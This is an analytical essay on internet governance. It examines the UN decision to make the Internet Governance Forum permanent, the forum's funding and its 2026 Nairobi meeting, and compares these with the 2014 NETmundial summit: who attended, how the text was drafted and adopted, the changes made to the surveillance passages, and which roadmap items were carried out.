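The UN General Assembly made the IGF "a permanent forum of the United Nations" in paragraph 99 of resolution 80/173. The Department of Economic and Social Affairs continues to host the secretariat, which is to have "appropriate staffing and resources, in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures". The forum must report every year to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development on how it is improving its methods. The Assembly called on other UN bodies to take the IGF's outcomes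 into account but did not ask the forum to negotiate any.

The hardest bargaining over the IGF was about the role of governments. According to the Internet Governance Project, some states, particularly in the Group of 77 and China (the main coalition of developing countries at the UN), wanted a separate forum for governments only. Instead, under the compromise in paragraph 101, the IGF is to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders".

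DENIC explains that even this made some people nervous, because a separate meeting of governments inside the IGF could gradually turn the whole forum into an intergovernmental organisation with the power to negotiate. The Internet Governance Project was less worried about the dialogue, which it called "not a bad idea, if it works as intended". It worried more that the forum had become permanent inside the UN. The group had wanted a permanent IGF independent of governments' institutions, alongside ICANN and the other private bodies that run parts of the internet. In its view, the UN had absorbed the IGF, but it left open whether the forum's ways of working would spread through the UN or the UN would make internet governance more governmental.

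Israel Rosas of the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, called the decision a "significant victory". Writing in a personal capacity in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, Rosas (2025) argued that a lasting mandate lets the IGF's community plan its programme and finances for the long term. Others who welcomed the decision were more guarded. Cassa and Esterhuysen quote the development specialist David Souter: "Permanence is not a solution, it is an opportunity."

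"Swallowed" is too strong a word for what changed in December 2025. The Secretary-General had convened the IGF and appointed its advisers since the early years, its secretariat already worked from the UN's Geneva office, and a UN department already held its money. The Internet Governance Project hoped for an independent IGF, but the forum had never been independent. The new reporting duty and the government dialogue tie the forum more closely to states, but how much that matters depends on how the dialogue develops. Rosas's point about planning is sound, provided that someone funds the plans.

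### What changed for Nairobi, and who pays

The first meeting under the permanent mandate runs in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. Its theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility", according to APC (2026), a civil society network.

The biggest change is to the work between meetings. The secretariat asked for proposals on priorities and received more than 60, according to DENIC. Four policy networks now replace the earlier networks and the best practice forums. They cover artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure. Carter co-leads the infrastructure network. Previously, the MAG usually chose new topics for the best practice forums every year, which gave a group little time to learn whether anybody had used its work. The New York experts suggested a three-year cycle.

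The experts advised against creating a new track for the government dialogue and preferred to adapt the ministerial sessions that host countries already hold. The MAG agreed in June and wanted the dialogue "fully embedded" in the multistakeholder forum, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 First Open Consultations and MAG Meeting* (2026). The dialogue's objectives still needed to be defined at that stage.

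The MAG also agreed to try out "policy labs", small sessions on how new technologies affect the internet. In the New York experts' version, each lab would produce a short paper with practical options for follow-up, and the IGF would test the format for a year. This is as close as the reforms come to agreed advice, but participants would not have to choose between the options, and they would start to disagree if they did.

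The MAG wanted to arrange the programme by subject instead of by type of session, so that newcomers could follow it more easily, but it kept all the existing types. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 schedule* (2026) lists 359 sessions in 14 rooms, so if the two counts are comparable, the meeting has grown by more than a third since Lillestrøm. A clearer timetable will help people find their way around, but it is even harder for participants to agree on anything together at a meeting of that size.

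The IGF is now permanent, but UN money has been slower to follow. Paragraph 99 did not set a sum, and the reference to budgetary procedures leaves the IGF to compete for funds like any other UN activity. During the negotiations, the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network (2025), which works on cross-border legal problems online, proposed calling for "a mix of core UN funding and voluntary contributions", but the final text does not include this wording. The General Assembly instead invited the Secretary-General to propose, during its eightieth session, a way to ensure "sustainable funding". That session ended in September 2026.

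Governments made the forum permanent at a bad time for UN funding. That same month, their budget committee approved a UN budget for 2026 that cut spending by about 15 per cent and staffing by nearly 19 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026* (2025). By April the experts in New York expected the regular budget to provide "partial" support, while voluntary contributions would still cover most of the cost of staff, premises and activities. They suggested raising more contributions from telecommunications operators and technology companies, which would make the forum more dependent on businesses it has struggled to attract to its sessions.

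## Which meeting had the better claim to speak for everyone?

In the preamble to their statement, NETmundial's participants described a process "involving thousands of people" from around the world. Even if nobody took part twice, the organisers' counts of 1,480 participants, 188 submissions and 280 online commenters add up to 1,948, just short of two thousand. The IGF draws several times as many people every year but issues no text in their name, so it has never had to claim to speak for them.

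### Who was in the room

Two months after NETmundial, its chair, Virgílio Almeida, presented a breakdown of the 1,229 participants by group, which Brown and colleagues reproduce. The table compares it with the IGF's attendance statistics for its two latest annual meetings, in Riyadh and Lillestrøm.

| Share of participants | NETmundial, São Paulo, 2014 | IGF, Riyadh, 2024 | IGF, Lillestrøm, 2025 |
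|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 38.5% | 48% | 27% |
| Civil society | 18.1% | 12% | 32% |
| Business | 14.4% | 25% | 19% |
| Technical community | 12.4% | 7% | 15% |
| Academia | 9.8% | within civil society | within civil society |
| Other (at the IGF, mostly international organisations) | 6.8% | 8% | 7% |

The figures for Lillestrøm cover both online and on-site participants. The IGF also gives a second set for that year, in which government participants made up 35 per cent, but it seems to cover only those who attended in person.

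Governments' share of the participants at NETmundial is uncertain and could be anywhere from a fifth to two-fifths. Almeida said at the closing session that governments made up 19 per cent of more than 900 people. On those figures, civil society was the largest group, with 23 per cent. The later figure of 38.5 per cent implies about 473 officials, but the organisers had limited each government to three people, and 97 countries with three each would have sent only 291. Perhaps the limit did not apply to Brazil's own officials, or the foreign ministry, which registered governments separately, let more people in.

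Governments dominated the opening ceremony, with 26 of the 31 speaking slots. They lost that advantage in the working sessions, where everyone queued at the microphones and had the same two minutes to speak.

Uneven geographic representation was a bigger weakness. Brazil and the United States had the most participants. Of the next 19 countries, nine belonged to the UN's Western group (Western Europe with Canada, Australia and a few others), five to Latin America, three to Asia, and one each to Eastern Europe and Africa. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, counted 77 people on site from Africa, about 6 per cent of the total. African governments had better formal representation, with three of the twelve places for co-hosting countries. The organisers set up a travel fund only about three weeks before the meeting, and applicants heard back so late that many had found other money or given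 up. Google paid for some campaigners from developing countries to attend, through a fund that APC administered.

The IGF has the same difficulty, but its host changes every year. Anriette Esterhuysen, a co-author of the NETmundial study, reports in *From fellow travellers to active drivers* (2025) that Africans made up 44 per cent of participants when Ethiopia hosted in 2022 and 8 per cent when Japan hosted a year later. Civil society's share fell from 24 per cent in Japan to 12 per cent in Riyadh, because many organisations did not want to travel to, or appear to endorse, a country whose government they felt did not respect digital rights. In Riyadh, half the participants came from the Asia-Pacific group, which includes Saudi Arabia, and 16 per cent came from the Western group. In Lillestrøm, the two groups' shares were reversed.

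No single IGF therefore represents the world much better than NETmundial did. Because the IGF moves from place to place, over several years it reaches people whom a one-off meeting in São Paulo could not, although its attendees change from year to year. In Riyadh, 64 per cent were there for the first time. Remote hubs also extend the forum's reach. Lillestrøm had 33, as many as NETmundial, and two-thirds of Lillestrøm's hubs were in Africa.

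Shares by group can also mislead, because a meeting can seat its groups in similar numbers and still hear from very few states. NETmundial+10, the 2024 follow-up, was well balanced by group. CGI.br's *NETmundial+10 Snapshot* (2024) counts 89 people on site from civil society, 86 from governments, 77 from the technical community, 73 from academia and 71 from business. But the officials came from only 15 countries, according to CircleID's *NETmundial+10* (2024), and governments sent 6.49 per cent of the responses to the consultation before the meeting, against civil society's 40.26 per cent.

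The IGF has had much longer to settle its rules, but people still complain about them. Brown and colleagues asked in 2016 for the names of everyone nominated to its advisory group and the criteria for choosing among them. Nine years later, Esterhuysen found that anonymous ratings of workshop proposals and informal ways of deciding still put Africans at a disadvantage. When the IGF asked for suggestions after Lillestrøm, 20 of the 56 replies came from Africa and eight from the Western group, so the people who most want the forum to change are evidently not those who find it easiest to attend. Still, losing an hour-long workshop at the IGF is less serious than having an amendment disappear at NETmundial, because NETmundial's text claimed to speak for the delegates whose amendments were left out.

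### What participants thought of the procedure

Brown and colleagues ran the only substantial survey of NETmundial's participants. They invited everyone who had registered, received 210 replies, and kept 167 after removing incomplete answers and people who had not taken part. They reported that these 167 were 27.24 per cent of all participants, which would mean that about 613 people took part. The organisers counted 1,229 participants, which would make the share 13.6 per cent.

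Respondents liked the general design. Some 88 per cent thought the organising committees had definitely or somewhat strengthened the role of the different groups, and 89 per cent found it useful to have a draft before the meeting. They were much less positive about the drafting in São Paulo. While 42 per cent thought it was transparent enough, 35 per cent thought it was not. Only 27 per cent thought the groups were equally represented among the drafters, and 47 per cent did not know who had written the first draft. About half said their representatives on the committees had kept them informed, and most had played no part in choosing those representatives.

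The survey is often a useful guide to what went wrong but a poor measure of how many people consented. Civil society supplied 35 per cent of respondents and governments 11 per cent, or about 18 officials. Up to 22 respondents had sat on the two main committees or in the drafting groups, so as many as one in eight were judging their own work. The researchers were also close to the meeting. One of them, Marilia Maciel, had served on the committee that wrote the draft, and Jeanette Hofmann, who had explained the rules from the stage, commented on the study before publication.

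The 55 per cent who accepted rough consensus were asked whether the meeting "should have" used that method, not whether it had reached rough consensus. A respondent could have approved of the method while thinking that Almeida applied it badly. Brown and colleagues do not break down this answer by group, so nobody can correct for the missing officials.

Many respondents were insiders or campaigners, who probably rated the meeting too favourably because it gave campaigners an unusual amount of room, so their criticisms are more believable than their praise. The sample probably doesn't explain the confusion about who was drafting the text, since people who had helped to organise the meeting would have known.

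Among respondents, 38 per cent thought civil society should have had more influence and 35 per cent thought business should have had less. This is not surprising, since campaigners outnumbered officials three to one, but Brown and colleagues report that every group thought civil society should have had a stronger voice.

### Objections after the applause

The four speakers who took the floor after the standing ovation raised differing objections. Russia's delegate attacked the procedure. Besides complaining about the drafting committee, he told NETmundial's closing session that the organisers had changed announced rules during the event and ignored every Russian suggestion, including those made at the governments' meeting on 22 April. He proposed that participants merely note the text as a report by the organising committee.

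India's delegate had also asked in the working sessions for something weaker, a chairman's summary. He did not want to block the document, but had no mandate to associate India with many of its recommendations. Cuba's delegate entered reservations and wanted the UN to take over the discussion. Niels ten Oever, speaking for a group of civil society organisations, thanked Brazil and said they valued having been part of the process. He criticised the document's content but did not dispute the meeting's right to adopt it.

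Some of these objections don't match the text that delegates had just heard. Cuba's delegate complained that it left out the WSIS agreements and the right to development, and India's delegate complained that it did not call for democratic and transparent internet governance. Hofmann and her colleague Adam Peake had read out passages on all of these. According to Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on UN Sustainable Development* (2014), a bulletin from a campaign group for developing countries, the word "democratic" was seen as a concession to India and others. The delegates may have wanted stronger or more exact wording, but it is at least as likely that they had prepared their statements before they could study the final version, which would support India's complaint about time.

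RIPE NCC, the body that hands out internet addresses in Europe, counts the adoption as consensus in its notice *NETmundial Concludes With Multistakeholder Statement*. Brown and colleagues do too, with a footnote about the dissenters, but Third World Network reported that there was no consensus. At the UN, states often let a text pass and then explain which parts they do not accept. India's statement fits that custom, but Russia's does not, because its delegate was still proposing a different kind of document. In a UN meeting, he could have made that proposal and asked for a vote before the chair closed the matter.

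Under rough consensus, the chair is supposed to hear objections before declaring agreement. The working sessions had heard objections to the April draft, but nobody in the hall could object to the final version until after the ovation, so the meeting did not meet its own standard at the last step. The document could accurately have been described as "adopted by acclamation, with reservations".

Hearing the four speakers first would probably not have changed the result, but Almeida would have had to explain why he thought the objections too few to matter. The order also makes it hard to tell why other delegations stayed silent. Intellectual Property Watch reported that delegates from China and Saudi Arabia had joined Russia's in pressing for a special role for states, and ten Oever told Elektor on the last day that China and Iran seemed to be blocking a consensus document. Yet China, Saudi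 Arabia and Iran did not ask for the floor that evening. They may have accepted the text or seen little point in arguing with a cheering audience.

The organisers then invited one speaker from each group to close the meeting. David Martinon, a French diplomat, spoke for governments and called the statement a very good document, minutes after three governments had declined to support it.

### Who may agree on other people's behalf?

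The Just Net Coalition, a network of campaign groups, argued that only bodies answerable to citizens may decide public policy for them. Its response to the statement, reprinted by Third World Network, cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which everyone may take part in public affairs directly or through freely chosen representatives. Companies are neither citizens nor elected, so giving them an equal say reduces the say that citizens have through their governments. The coalition wanted companies and campaigners to widen the discussion, but democratic institutions to make the decision or be able to overturn it. India's delegate made a more practical version of the case, saying he had to consult people at home, inside and outside government, before accepting anything.

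This is a serious argument, and one of Brown and colleagues' interviewees took it further, fearing that consensus decisions give powerful companies a veto. NETmundial gave nobody a formal veto, but its drafters left out paragraphs they did not expect participants to accept, which gave any group known to be stubborn something close to one.

But an argument from answerability does not support all states equally. It helps India far more than Cuba, where voters cannot replace the single ruling party. It also works badly across borders. The affair began with surveillance for which the United States government answered to American voters, while Brazilians had no vote. Even a meeting of democratic governments could agree to something that harmed people they did not represent. The coalition also accepted decisions that elected bodies can override, and a non-binding text meets that condition. Its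 supporters could reply that such texts gain weight through repetition, as some observers told Third World Network they expected. But a parliament can still ignore a text, however often people quote it.

APC, the Internet Society and Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project start from the network instead of the state. They argue that decisions about the internet affect people in many countries and depend on the companies and engineers who run the equipment, so all of these groups should take part. NETmundial's participants adopted much the same principle, that anyone affected by a process "should be able to participate" in it. Shortly before the meeting, Mueller and Wagner, in *Finding a Formula for Brazil*, described the fear that trust would collapse after Snowden's disclosures and leave the internet in "national walled gardens". Governments could each create one without consulting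 the people they cut off. Fraundorfer (2017), in *Brazil's Organization of the NETmundial Meeting*, treats the summit as an example of governance more democratic than the state system.

There is some evidence that people with few seats still had their concerns heard. Access Now compared the African submissions with the final statement and found that the statement generally reflected their priorities, though often in vaguer wording. Net neutrality, which Tunisia's government and several African groups had wanted, was put off. But a text general enough for 97 countries will match most people's priorities to some extent, so the overlap does not prove that the African submissions had much influence.

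The best reply is that attending is of little use to someone who cannot agree to anything there. India ran out of time, and Brown and colleagues report that many other governments also felt they had no proper chance to review and approve the text. Campaigners who speak for a coalition also need time to consult its members. In the survey, 58 per cent wanted another round of public comment before adoption. A pause of a week or two would have met most of this objection, though some of the agreement might have been lost in the meantime.

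CircleID's *NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement Concludes Act One of 2014* (2014) discusses another option, in which governments agree among themselves before taking their common view to the wider meeting. That would give officials time, but once governments had negotiated a position line by line, everyone else could change little of it. The article also questions whether governments, which can make and enforce laws, would ever accept being one group among several.

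Deciding who counts as affected is also difficult. The participants of NETmundial+10 listed end users among the groups that should be fully involved, as the 2014 participants had. But there was no microphone for users in São Paulo, and it is hard to see who could have used one to speak for billions of people.

The remaining argument is that the UN's universality gives even a forum that decides nothing a legitimacy that no host can match. Every member state helped create the IGF, and none needs one government's goodwill to be invited. Cuba's delegate used this argument when he asked for the discussion to move to the UN. NETmundial's own participants seem to have given it some weight. In a 2014 commentary for the Potomac Institute, an American research organisation, McArdle found fifteen passages in the NETmundial statement that assigned or suggested work, and the only concrete assignments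 went to UN bodies or conferences. McArdle considered this a win for the multilateral side, but that reading assumes that everything under the UN is for states alone, and the statement gave some of the work to the IGF, where anyone may speak.

Universal membership gives the General Assembly authority because every state can vote on what it adopts, but the IGF has nothing to vote on. Its open invitation also does not bring everyone in, as the swing in attendance from Riyadh to Lillestrøm shows. Defenders can fairly answthat a forum that adopts no text cannot attribute views to people who don't hold them, so those who stay away lose less. That gives the IGF the better claim to be the place where everyone may discuss the internet. NETmundial had the better claim to have consulted people on specific wording, but it could not claim to speak for everyone, because three governments refused their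 support and many others had no time to answer properly.

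## How much power did hosts and organisers have over the result?

A convenor can steer a meeting by deciding who is invited, what goes on the agenda, who drafts the text and who declares agreement. Brazil and ICANN, which started NETmundial together and helped to pay for it, strongly influenced the first three, and a Brazilian official alone declared agreement. But Brazil did not get the wording it wanted on surveillance or net neutrality, both of which Rousseff had raised at the UN. The organisers had much more power over the procedure than over the text, except perhaps for one sentence about ICANN.

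### Invitations and the agenda

Limits on numbers kept some people out of the hall, but the most important invitations were to the committees. Brown and colleagues report that the Brazilian government worked out the committees' structure with the technical organisations, including ICANN. Brazil's communications ministry then chose the governments for the high-level committee, which would review the final text. The United States, France, Germany and India had seats, but Russia and China did not. India objected to the result even though it had a seat.

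1net nominated the non-government members, so neither Brazil nor ICANN picked them directly. But 1net's chair, Adiel Akplogan, ran AfriNIC, which hands out internet addresses in Africa and belonged to the same group of technical organisations as ICANN. Almeida chose all four of the meeting's co-chairs, including Chehadé. The choice of co-chair for civil society caused a row, mostly because that person had no established record in internet governance.

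By November 2013, before anyone had sent in a proposal, Akplogan was reporting that success would depend on a joint declaration of principles and an "institutional framework". The agenda that the organisers set in January followed this plan closely. The agenda suited ICANN, whose future would come up under the roadmap. In March the United States announced that it meant to stop supervising the domain name system. An article that CircleID (2014) published after NETmundial accused ICANN of defining the follow-up talks so narrowly that it would keep the technical work for good. The agenda was older than the announcement, so ICANN can't have designed it around that news unless it had advance warning, but it was still helping to run and fund a meeting that would obviously affect it.

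### Holding the pen

Some of the most important edits came before the public could comment on a draft. Prakash (2014), in *Wikileaks releases Penultimate NetMundial Outcome Document*, told a mailing list on 8 April that WikiLeaks had published an early version. The campaigner Niels ten Oever told Elektor that the first text had referred explicitly to net neutrality and had been stronger on mass surveillance and ICANN's accountability before the high-level committee's comments weakened it.

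A comparison on Diffchecker, a website that sets two texts side by side, supports part of his account. The leaked draft had a line about keeping the internet neutral and "free from discrimination", and another about limiting the liability of intermediaries, but the version that went out for comment on 14 April had neither. Anyone who wanted these lines now had to argue for adding them, which is harder than defending a sentence already in the draft.

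According to Common Dreams' *US 'Silently' Stripping Open Net Protections* (2014), leaked edits show that the United States wanted to strike the word "equal" from the passage on network architecture and to change "must" to "should" where the draft required technical standards to be consistent with human rights. Neither edit had succeeded by 14 April. The adopted statement keeps the "must" but drops the promise of "equal technical treatment" for all data. The United States therefore got one of the two changes it wanted, but companies had also opposed net neutrality, so the American request may not have decided the matter.

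In São Paulo each of the two drafting groups included a Brazilian official. Brown and colleagues thought this very important, because a trained diplomat could point out which phrases governments had already accepted elsewhere. This helped the other drafters, but it also gave Brazil influence, since someone who knows the agreed phrases can often end an argument by citing one. Ten years later the organisers of NETmundial+10 named two pen holders for each section of their text, as a speaker explained in Digital Watch's *Closing plenary*, so participants at least knew whom to approach.

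### Four changes in the last session

The high-level committee reviewed the text on 24 April, after the public drafting had ended. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group) called this a closed meeting in which governments had the last say. Brown and colleagues report that observers could attend, as does Robin Gross, a campaigner who was in São Paulo, in *A Civil Society Perspective on NETmundial Final Outcome* (CircleID, 2014). Gross complained of last-minute insertions by "Hollywood, Government, ICANN" that nobody had discussed before. Observers could therefore see the changes but had no way to answer them. Brown and colleagues trace four changes to ICANN, France, Brazil and the United States.

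ICANN's change concerned the IANA functions, the formal name for keeping the internet's master records. Some participants wanted "structural separation", meaning that the organisation making policy for domain names would not also keep the records. ICANN did both. The Internet Governance Project, which had campaigned for separation, says ICANN used all its resources to get the language removed, and that it was taken out, put back and finally weakened. The drafts fit this account, since the April version doesn't mention separation and in the adopted version participants only find it "desirable to discuss the adequate relation between the policy and operational aspects".

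The Project was a party to this dispute, but Brown and colleagues give the same account of how it ended. Of all the events at the meeting, this one came closest to capture, because an organiser and funder weakened a sentence about its own structure when most participants could no longer reply. But it acted through the committee that was supposed to review the text, and it didn't manage to remove the subject altogether.

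France asked for the change on intermediaries. The drafters' text had protected them "from liability for the actions of their users", within the limits of the law, according to Intellectual Property Watch. Under the adopted version, limits on liability should promote economic growth and creativity, and everyone should cooperate to deter illegal activity. In Technology Liberation Front's *NETmundial wrap up* (2014), a participant blames the United States instead and traces the new text to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both accounts could be right, since both countries belong to the OECD and either could have proposed wording the other had already accepted. Campaigners still gained something compared with the April draft, which had no passage on intermediaries. In their closing statement, which APC published, they welcomed the addition but regretted the lack of safeguards for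 due process.

Brazil brought back the phrase "respective roles and responsibilities". The April draft had included it among the principles, but participants agreed to remove it, according to the same participant. This person was present when the drafters approved their final version and heard nothing about the phrase returning. Under the adopted statement, these roles are to be "interpreted in a flexible manner". The Internet Governance Project took this sentence as a rejection of the Tunis Agenda's fixed roles, while a reader who replied to its article took it as a plain reference to them. Brazil had set out to reconcile the two camps, and it probably could not have got more than a phrase that each could interpret its own way.

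### The surveillance passage, from draft to adoption

The United States asked to delete some of the text on mass surveillance. The main passage on the subject, in the roadmap, went through three known versions.

| Version | Main points of the roadmap passage |
|---|---|
| Leaked draft, 8 April | Mass surveillance undermines trust in the internet and "contradicts some of the principles proposed in this document" |
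| Public draft, 14 April | "Mass and arbitrary surveillance" undermines trust; surveillance, "including mass surveillance", should respect states' human rights obligations; more dialogue is needed |
| Adopted statement, 24 April | "Mass and arbitrary surveillance" undermines trust; "state and non-state actors" should respect human rights law when they collect and process personal data; more dialogue is needed |

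Access Now's *Spotlight on Internet Governance Part Four* had welcomed the claim that mass surveillance contradicts the principles, but that claim disappeared before the public consultation. So did a reference to the "Necessary and Proportionate" principles, a set of limits on surveillance that campaigners had drawn up. EFF complained in particular about the loss of that reference.

The draft released on 14 April (NETmundial, 2014) then drew 32 comments on this paragraph. Nobody had checked the commenters' identities. The secretariat's summary of the consultation (NETmundial, 2014) records a comment in the British government's name that asked for the deletion of "including mass surveillance" because human rights law does not use the term. Five civil society comments opposed this. Another commenter, also writing as a government, wanted to delete much the same words because they seemed to imply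 that some mass surveillance could be lawful, which the commenter said no democracy could accept. Civil society commenters asked for tests of necessity and proportionality and for review by judges. One business commenter wanted to cut "human rights" from "human rights law".

The adopted roadmap omits the words "including mass surveillance". A longer version of the phrase appears under privacy in the statement's other half, the principles, where NETmundial called for a review of surveillance laws and practices. The wording nearly matches a sentence in a December 2013 General Assembly resolution sponsored by Brazil and Germany. Brazil therefore lost a phrase from the roadmap but secured a sentence in the principles, one that governments had already accepted in New York. Campaigners had wanted far more. Best Bits, a civil society network, preferred wording that described mass surveillance as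 a "fundamental human rights violation".

The word "arbitrary" was already in the draft of 14 April, so nobody inserted it in São Paulo, and none of the edits that the secretariat listed for this paragraph changed it. The Internet Governance Project objected to the word, arguing that someone had inserted it as an escape clause for the United States and Britain, which can claim that their surveillance is targeted. The worry about its effect is reasonable, because "mass and arbitrary" can be read as covering only surveillance that is both.

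One commenter also asked to strike "arbitrary" from the passage on freedom of expression, and ten others agreed. The word does not appear in the adopted version of that passage. A drafter may have used the word out of habit, since the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the statement cites, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy.

Brown and colleagues report that the United States asked for a deletion in the last session, and the roadmap did lose a mention of mass surveillance, so the United States was probably partly responsible. Privacy International's *NETMundial* also points to American pressure, and says the cautious approach of states such as Sweden prevailed over heavy lobbying by Brazil and Germany. That account needs some care, because it wrongly says that the final roadmap leaves out mass surveillance, when the opening sentence on the subject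 survived unchanged.

The British comment had asked for the same deletion days earlier, and so had a government that opposed mass surveillance outright. When parties want the same words removed for different reasons, the removal does not show whose reason prevailed. Brown and colleagues do not say which words the United States wanted out. It is even less clear who added "non-state actors", which extended the duty to companies and shifted some attention away from governments. The Technology Liberation Front's participant says nobody consulted the drafting room about it.

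### Can word counts measure influence?

Milovanović and Radunović of DiploFoundation, a Swiss and Maltese organisation that trains diplomats, analysed 181 submissions more systematically, using text-mining software to look for patterns across them. Brown and colleagues used the results in their own study.

The researchers began with a list of almost 5,000 manually approved terms connected with internet governance and counted how often each term appeared in each document. They then used latent Dirichlet allocation to group terms that tended to occur together into topics. Each topic is a set of probabilities, one for each term, and each document is a mixture of topics. If the only topics were human rights and domain names, a submission that was 70 per cent human rights and 30 per cent domain names would be close to a statement with a 65–35 mixture and far from one with a 10–90 mixture. The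 researchers used more than two topics and measured how far each submission was from the final statement.

Government submissions were the closest on average. Submissions from civil society and business were much less close, and those from academics were the farthest. The closest single document, however, came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, followed by those from Poland and Argentina.

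Brown and colleagues treat closeness between texts as a sign of influence, which is a mistake, or at least a large assumption. Term counts show what a document is about much better than which side its author takes. A submission demanding an end to mass surveillance and one defending it would share many terms. Governments and drafters also borrowed from the same UN documents, so their texts would look alike even if no drafter had read any government submission. Academics may have written in a different style.

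The late changes show the problem most clearly. Brazil, France and the United States all won changes in the last session, but the three governments whose submissions were closest to the statement were Argentina, South Korea and Poland. ICANN got its way on one sentence, which would hardly alter the statement's overall mix of topics.

Comparing positions would be a better test. Intellectual Property Watch's *Quantitative Analysis of Contributions to NETmundial Meeting* (2014) sorted 187 submissions by their positions on issues disputed for a decade. This separates supporters from opponents, but it came out a month before the meeting, too early to show who won.

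DiploFoundation also had a stake in the text. It planned to present its own draft declaration, based on the same kind of analysis, at the launch of the Geneva Internet Platform on 8 April, according to Digital Watch's *[Webinar] NETmundial*. The platform's director, Jovan Kurbalija, had a civil society seat on the high-level committee. Neither fact is a reason to distrust the counting.

In the survey, participants thought the statement represented governments' interests best, which matches the text mining. The results differ on who did worst: participants thought civil society's interests were the least well represented, and 56 per cent thought academics had had about the right amount of influence. The comparison is unclear because Brown and colleagues report academic submissions as the least influential, then a paragraph later say business submissions were.

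The two findings are compatible if they measure different things. Campaigners could get much of their vocabulary into the statement and still lose the sentences they cared about most, which is roughly what happened with surveillance. The participants' impressions are probably the better evidence of who won, even though many respondents were disappointed campaigners.

### Appointments, donors and hosts at the IGF

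The UN Secretary-General holds most of the power to appoint at the IGF. In 2022 he chose Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and a vice-president of Google, as the first chair of the Leadership Panel. Cerf was an obvious candidate on merit, but the choice also put an employee of one of the companies with most at stake at the head of the forum's most prominent committee.

Brown and colleagues wanted nominees' names to be published, a committee drawn from all groups to shortlist candidates to chair the advisory group, and the post to rotate among groups and regions. The Secretary-General would still have made the final choice, but outsiders could have seen whom he passed over.

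Donors have some leverage over the IGF secretariat because it relies on voluntary money, but they have no text to influence. During NETmundial, the head of Canada's domain name registry announced that a group of supporters would give the IGF at least $100,000 a year, as Intellectual Property Watch reported. That would be about 4 per cent of what donors gave in 2025, too little for any one member of the group to threaten much by leaving. A donor that provided a fifth of the budget would have more leverage, especially if the secretariat had to decide whether to give that donor's speakers a prominent session.

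The choice of host country has caused the loudest disputes. When Azerbaijan hosted the IGF in Baku in 2012, human rights groups objected that its government was jailing journalists and online critics. Neelie Kroes, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said afterwards that her advisers' computers had been hacked during the visit. Rights groups raised similar objections when Saudi Arabia hosted the forum in 2024, as people there were serving long prison sentences for social media posts. Some civil society organisations stayed away.

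The host of a standing forum has less say over the agenda than the host of a summit. Kenya proposed a theme for the 2026 meeting and the advisory group changed it. That would have been unlikely in São Paulo, where Brazil and its partners had settled the agenda before most participants registered. The secretariat compiles the forum's annual Messages, so the host can't control their wording either, and nobody declares agreement at the end of the meeting.

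A host country's laws and habits can matter more than its formal powers. EFF describes activists in São Paulo waving Snowden masks and banners at Rousseff during her opening speech to protest a data retention rule in the law she had just signed. Brown and colleagues recommended that the IGF follow NETmundial in allowing peaceful protest. UN rules apply inside an IGF venue, but a Saudi citizen who held up such a banner in Riyadh would still have had to live under Saudi law after the UN left.

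### Is capture less likely, or only less worthwhile?

Rotation makes lasting capture by a host less likely. Azerbaijan hosted the IGF for one year, could not appoint the advisory group and had no say over where the forum met next. But rotation also means that some governments that punish criticism will host meetings, and it does not limit the Secretary-General's power to appoint the advisory group.

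The IGF's lack of a final text mainly makes it less worth capturing. ICANN had good reason to fight over one sentence in São Paulo because people would quote it in the talks on ICANN's future, but nobody has the same reason to fight over a summary of an IGF workshop. A host can still gain prestige, which is presumably a large part of why governments with poor records on free expression offer to pay for the meeting.

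The WSIS review of 2025 is the best evidence for this view. Its sounding board gave regular access to the negotiation of a General Assembly text to people whom the Secretary-General had appointed to help run a discussion forum. This made their seats more valuable, although the appointment rules had not changed. If the IGF adopted Jordan Carter's idea of opt-in recommendations, governments and companies would have a similar reason to compete for seats every year. The Secretary-General would then find it much harder to defend choosing members without publishing the full list of candidates.

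## Were the promises of NETmundial and other crisis summits carried out?

Governments and technical bodies did much of what NETmundial's participants asked for in their roadmap. The UN extended the mandate of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the forum's volunteers did more between annual meetings, and the United States gave up its supervision of the domain name system. But in each case, the work had already begun or a decision was already due when NETmundial met in April 2014. Stable funding for the IGF required new money, and the forum moved further from it for years.

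In 2016, Brown and colleagues found that several UN texts had cited the NETmundial statement, but that people had paid little attention to following its principles or carrying out its roadmap. They suggested a critical review, perhaps at the IGF or at a fifth-anniversary meeting, but no such meeting took place in 2019.

### The roadmap item by item

The last column of the table is a judgement, since nobody can rerun 2014 without the meeting.

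| What participants asked for | Who took it up | What happened | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An IGF mandate longer than five years | UN General Assembly | Ten more years in December 2015; permanent since December 2025 | A renewal, probably; ten years instead of five is less certain |
| Guaranteed, stable IGF funding from more donors | Nobody in particular | Contributions fell by 61 per cent between 2013 and 2016 | It did not happen |
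| Discussion between the IGF's annual meetings | The IGF's advisory group and volunteers | Best practice forums produced work that other UN bodies received | Probably, though perhaps with different tools |
| An end to US supervision of internet names by September 2015 | The US Commerce Department and ICANN | Completed in October 2016 | Almost certainly |
| A "truly international" and more accountable ICANN | ICANN and its community | New accountability rules in 2016; ICANN stayed under California law | The rules, yes, because Washington insisted on them |
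| Dialogue on surveillance, and a review of surveillance laws | The UN Human Rights Council, for the dialogue | A new UN expert on privacy; nobody had the job of checking the laws | Yes, since Brazil and Germany were already pursuing it at the UN |

The General Assembly would have had to decide on the IGF in 2015 even without NETmundial, because the forum's second five-year term was running out and governments had agreed in Tunis to review WSIS that year. NETmundial could at most have affected the length of the renewal. The United Nations described the decision as an extension of the "existing mandate", so the forum got twice as long to do the same job. As a condition, the IGF had to keep improving its working methods and the participation of people from developing countries, according to the United Nations' *WSIS+10 outcome*.

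The resolution suggests that delegates were not working mainly from NETmundial. In the preamble, the UN General Assembly credited reviews by the science and technology commission, UNESCO and ITU, and it reaffirmed that internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis texts. CircleID (2016) points out that governments also "took note" of NETmundial. In UN usage, that phrase acknowledges an event without approving it.

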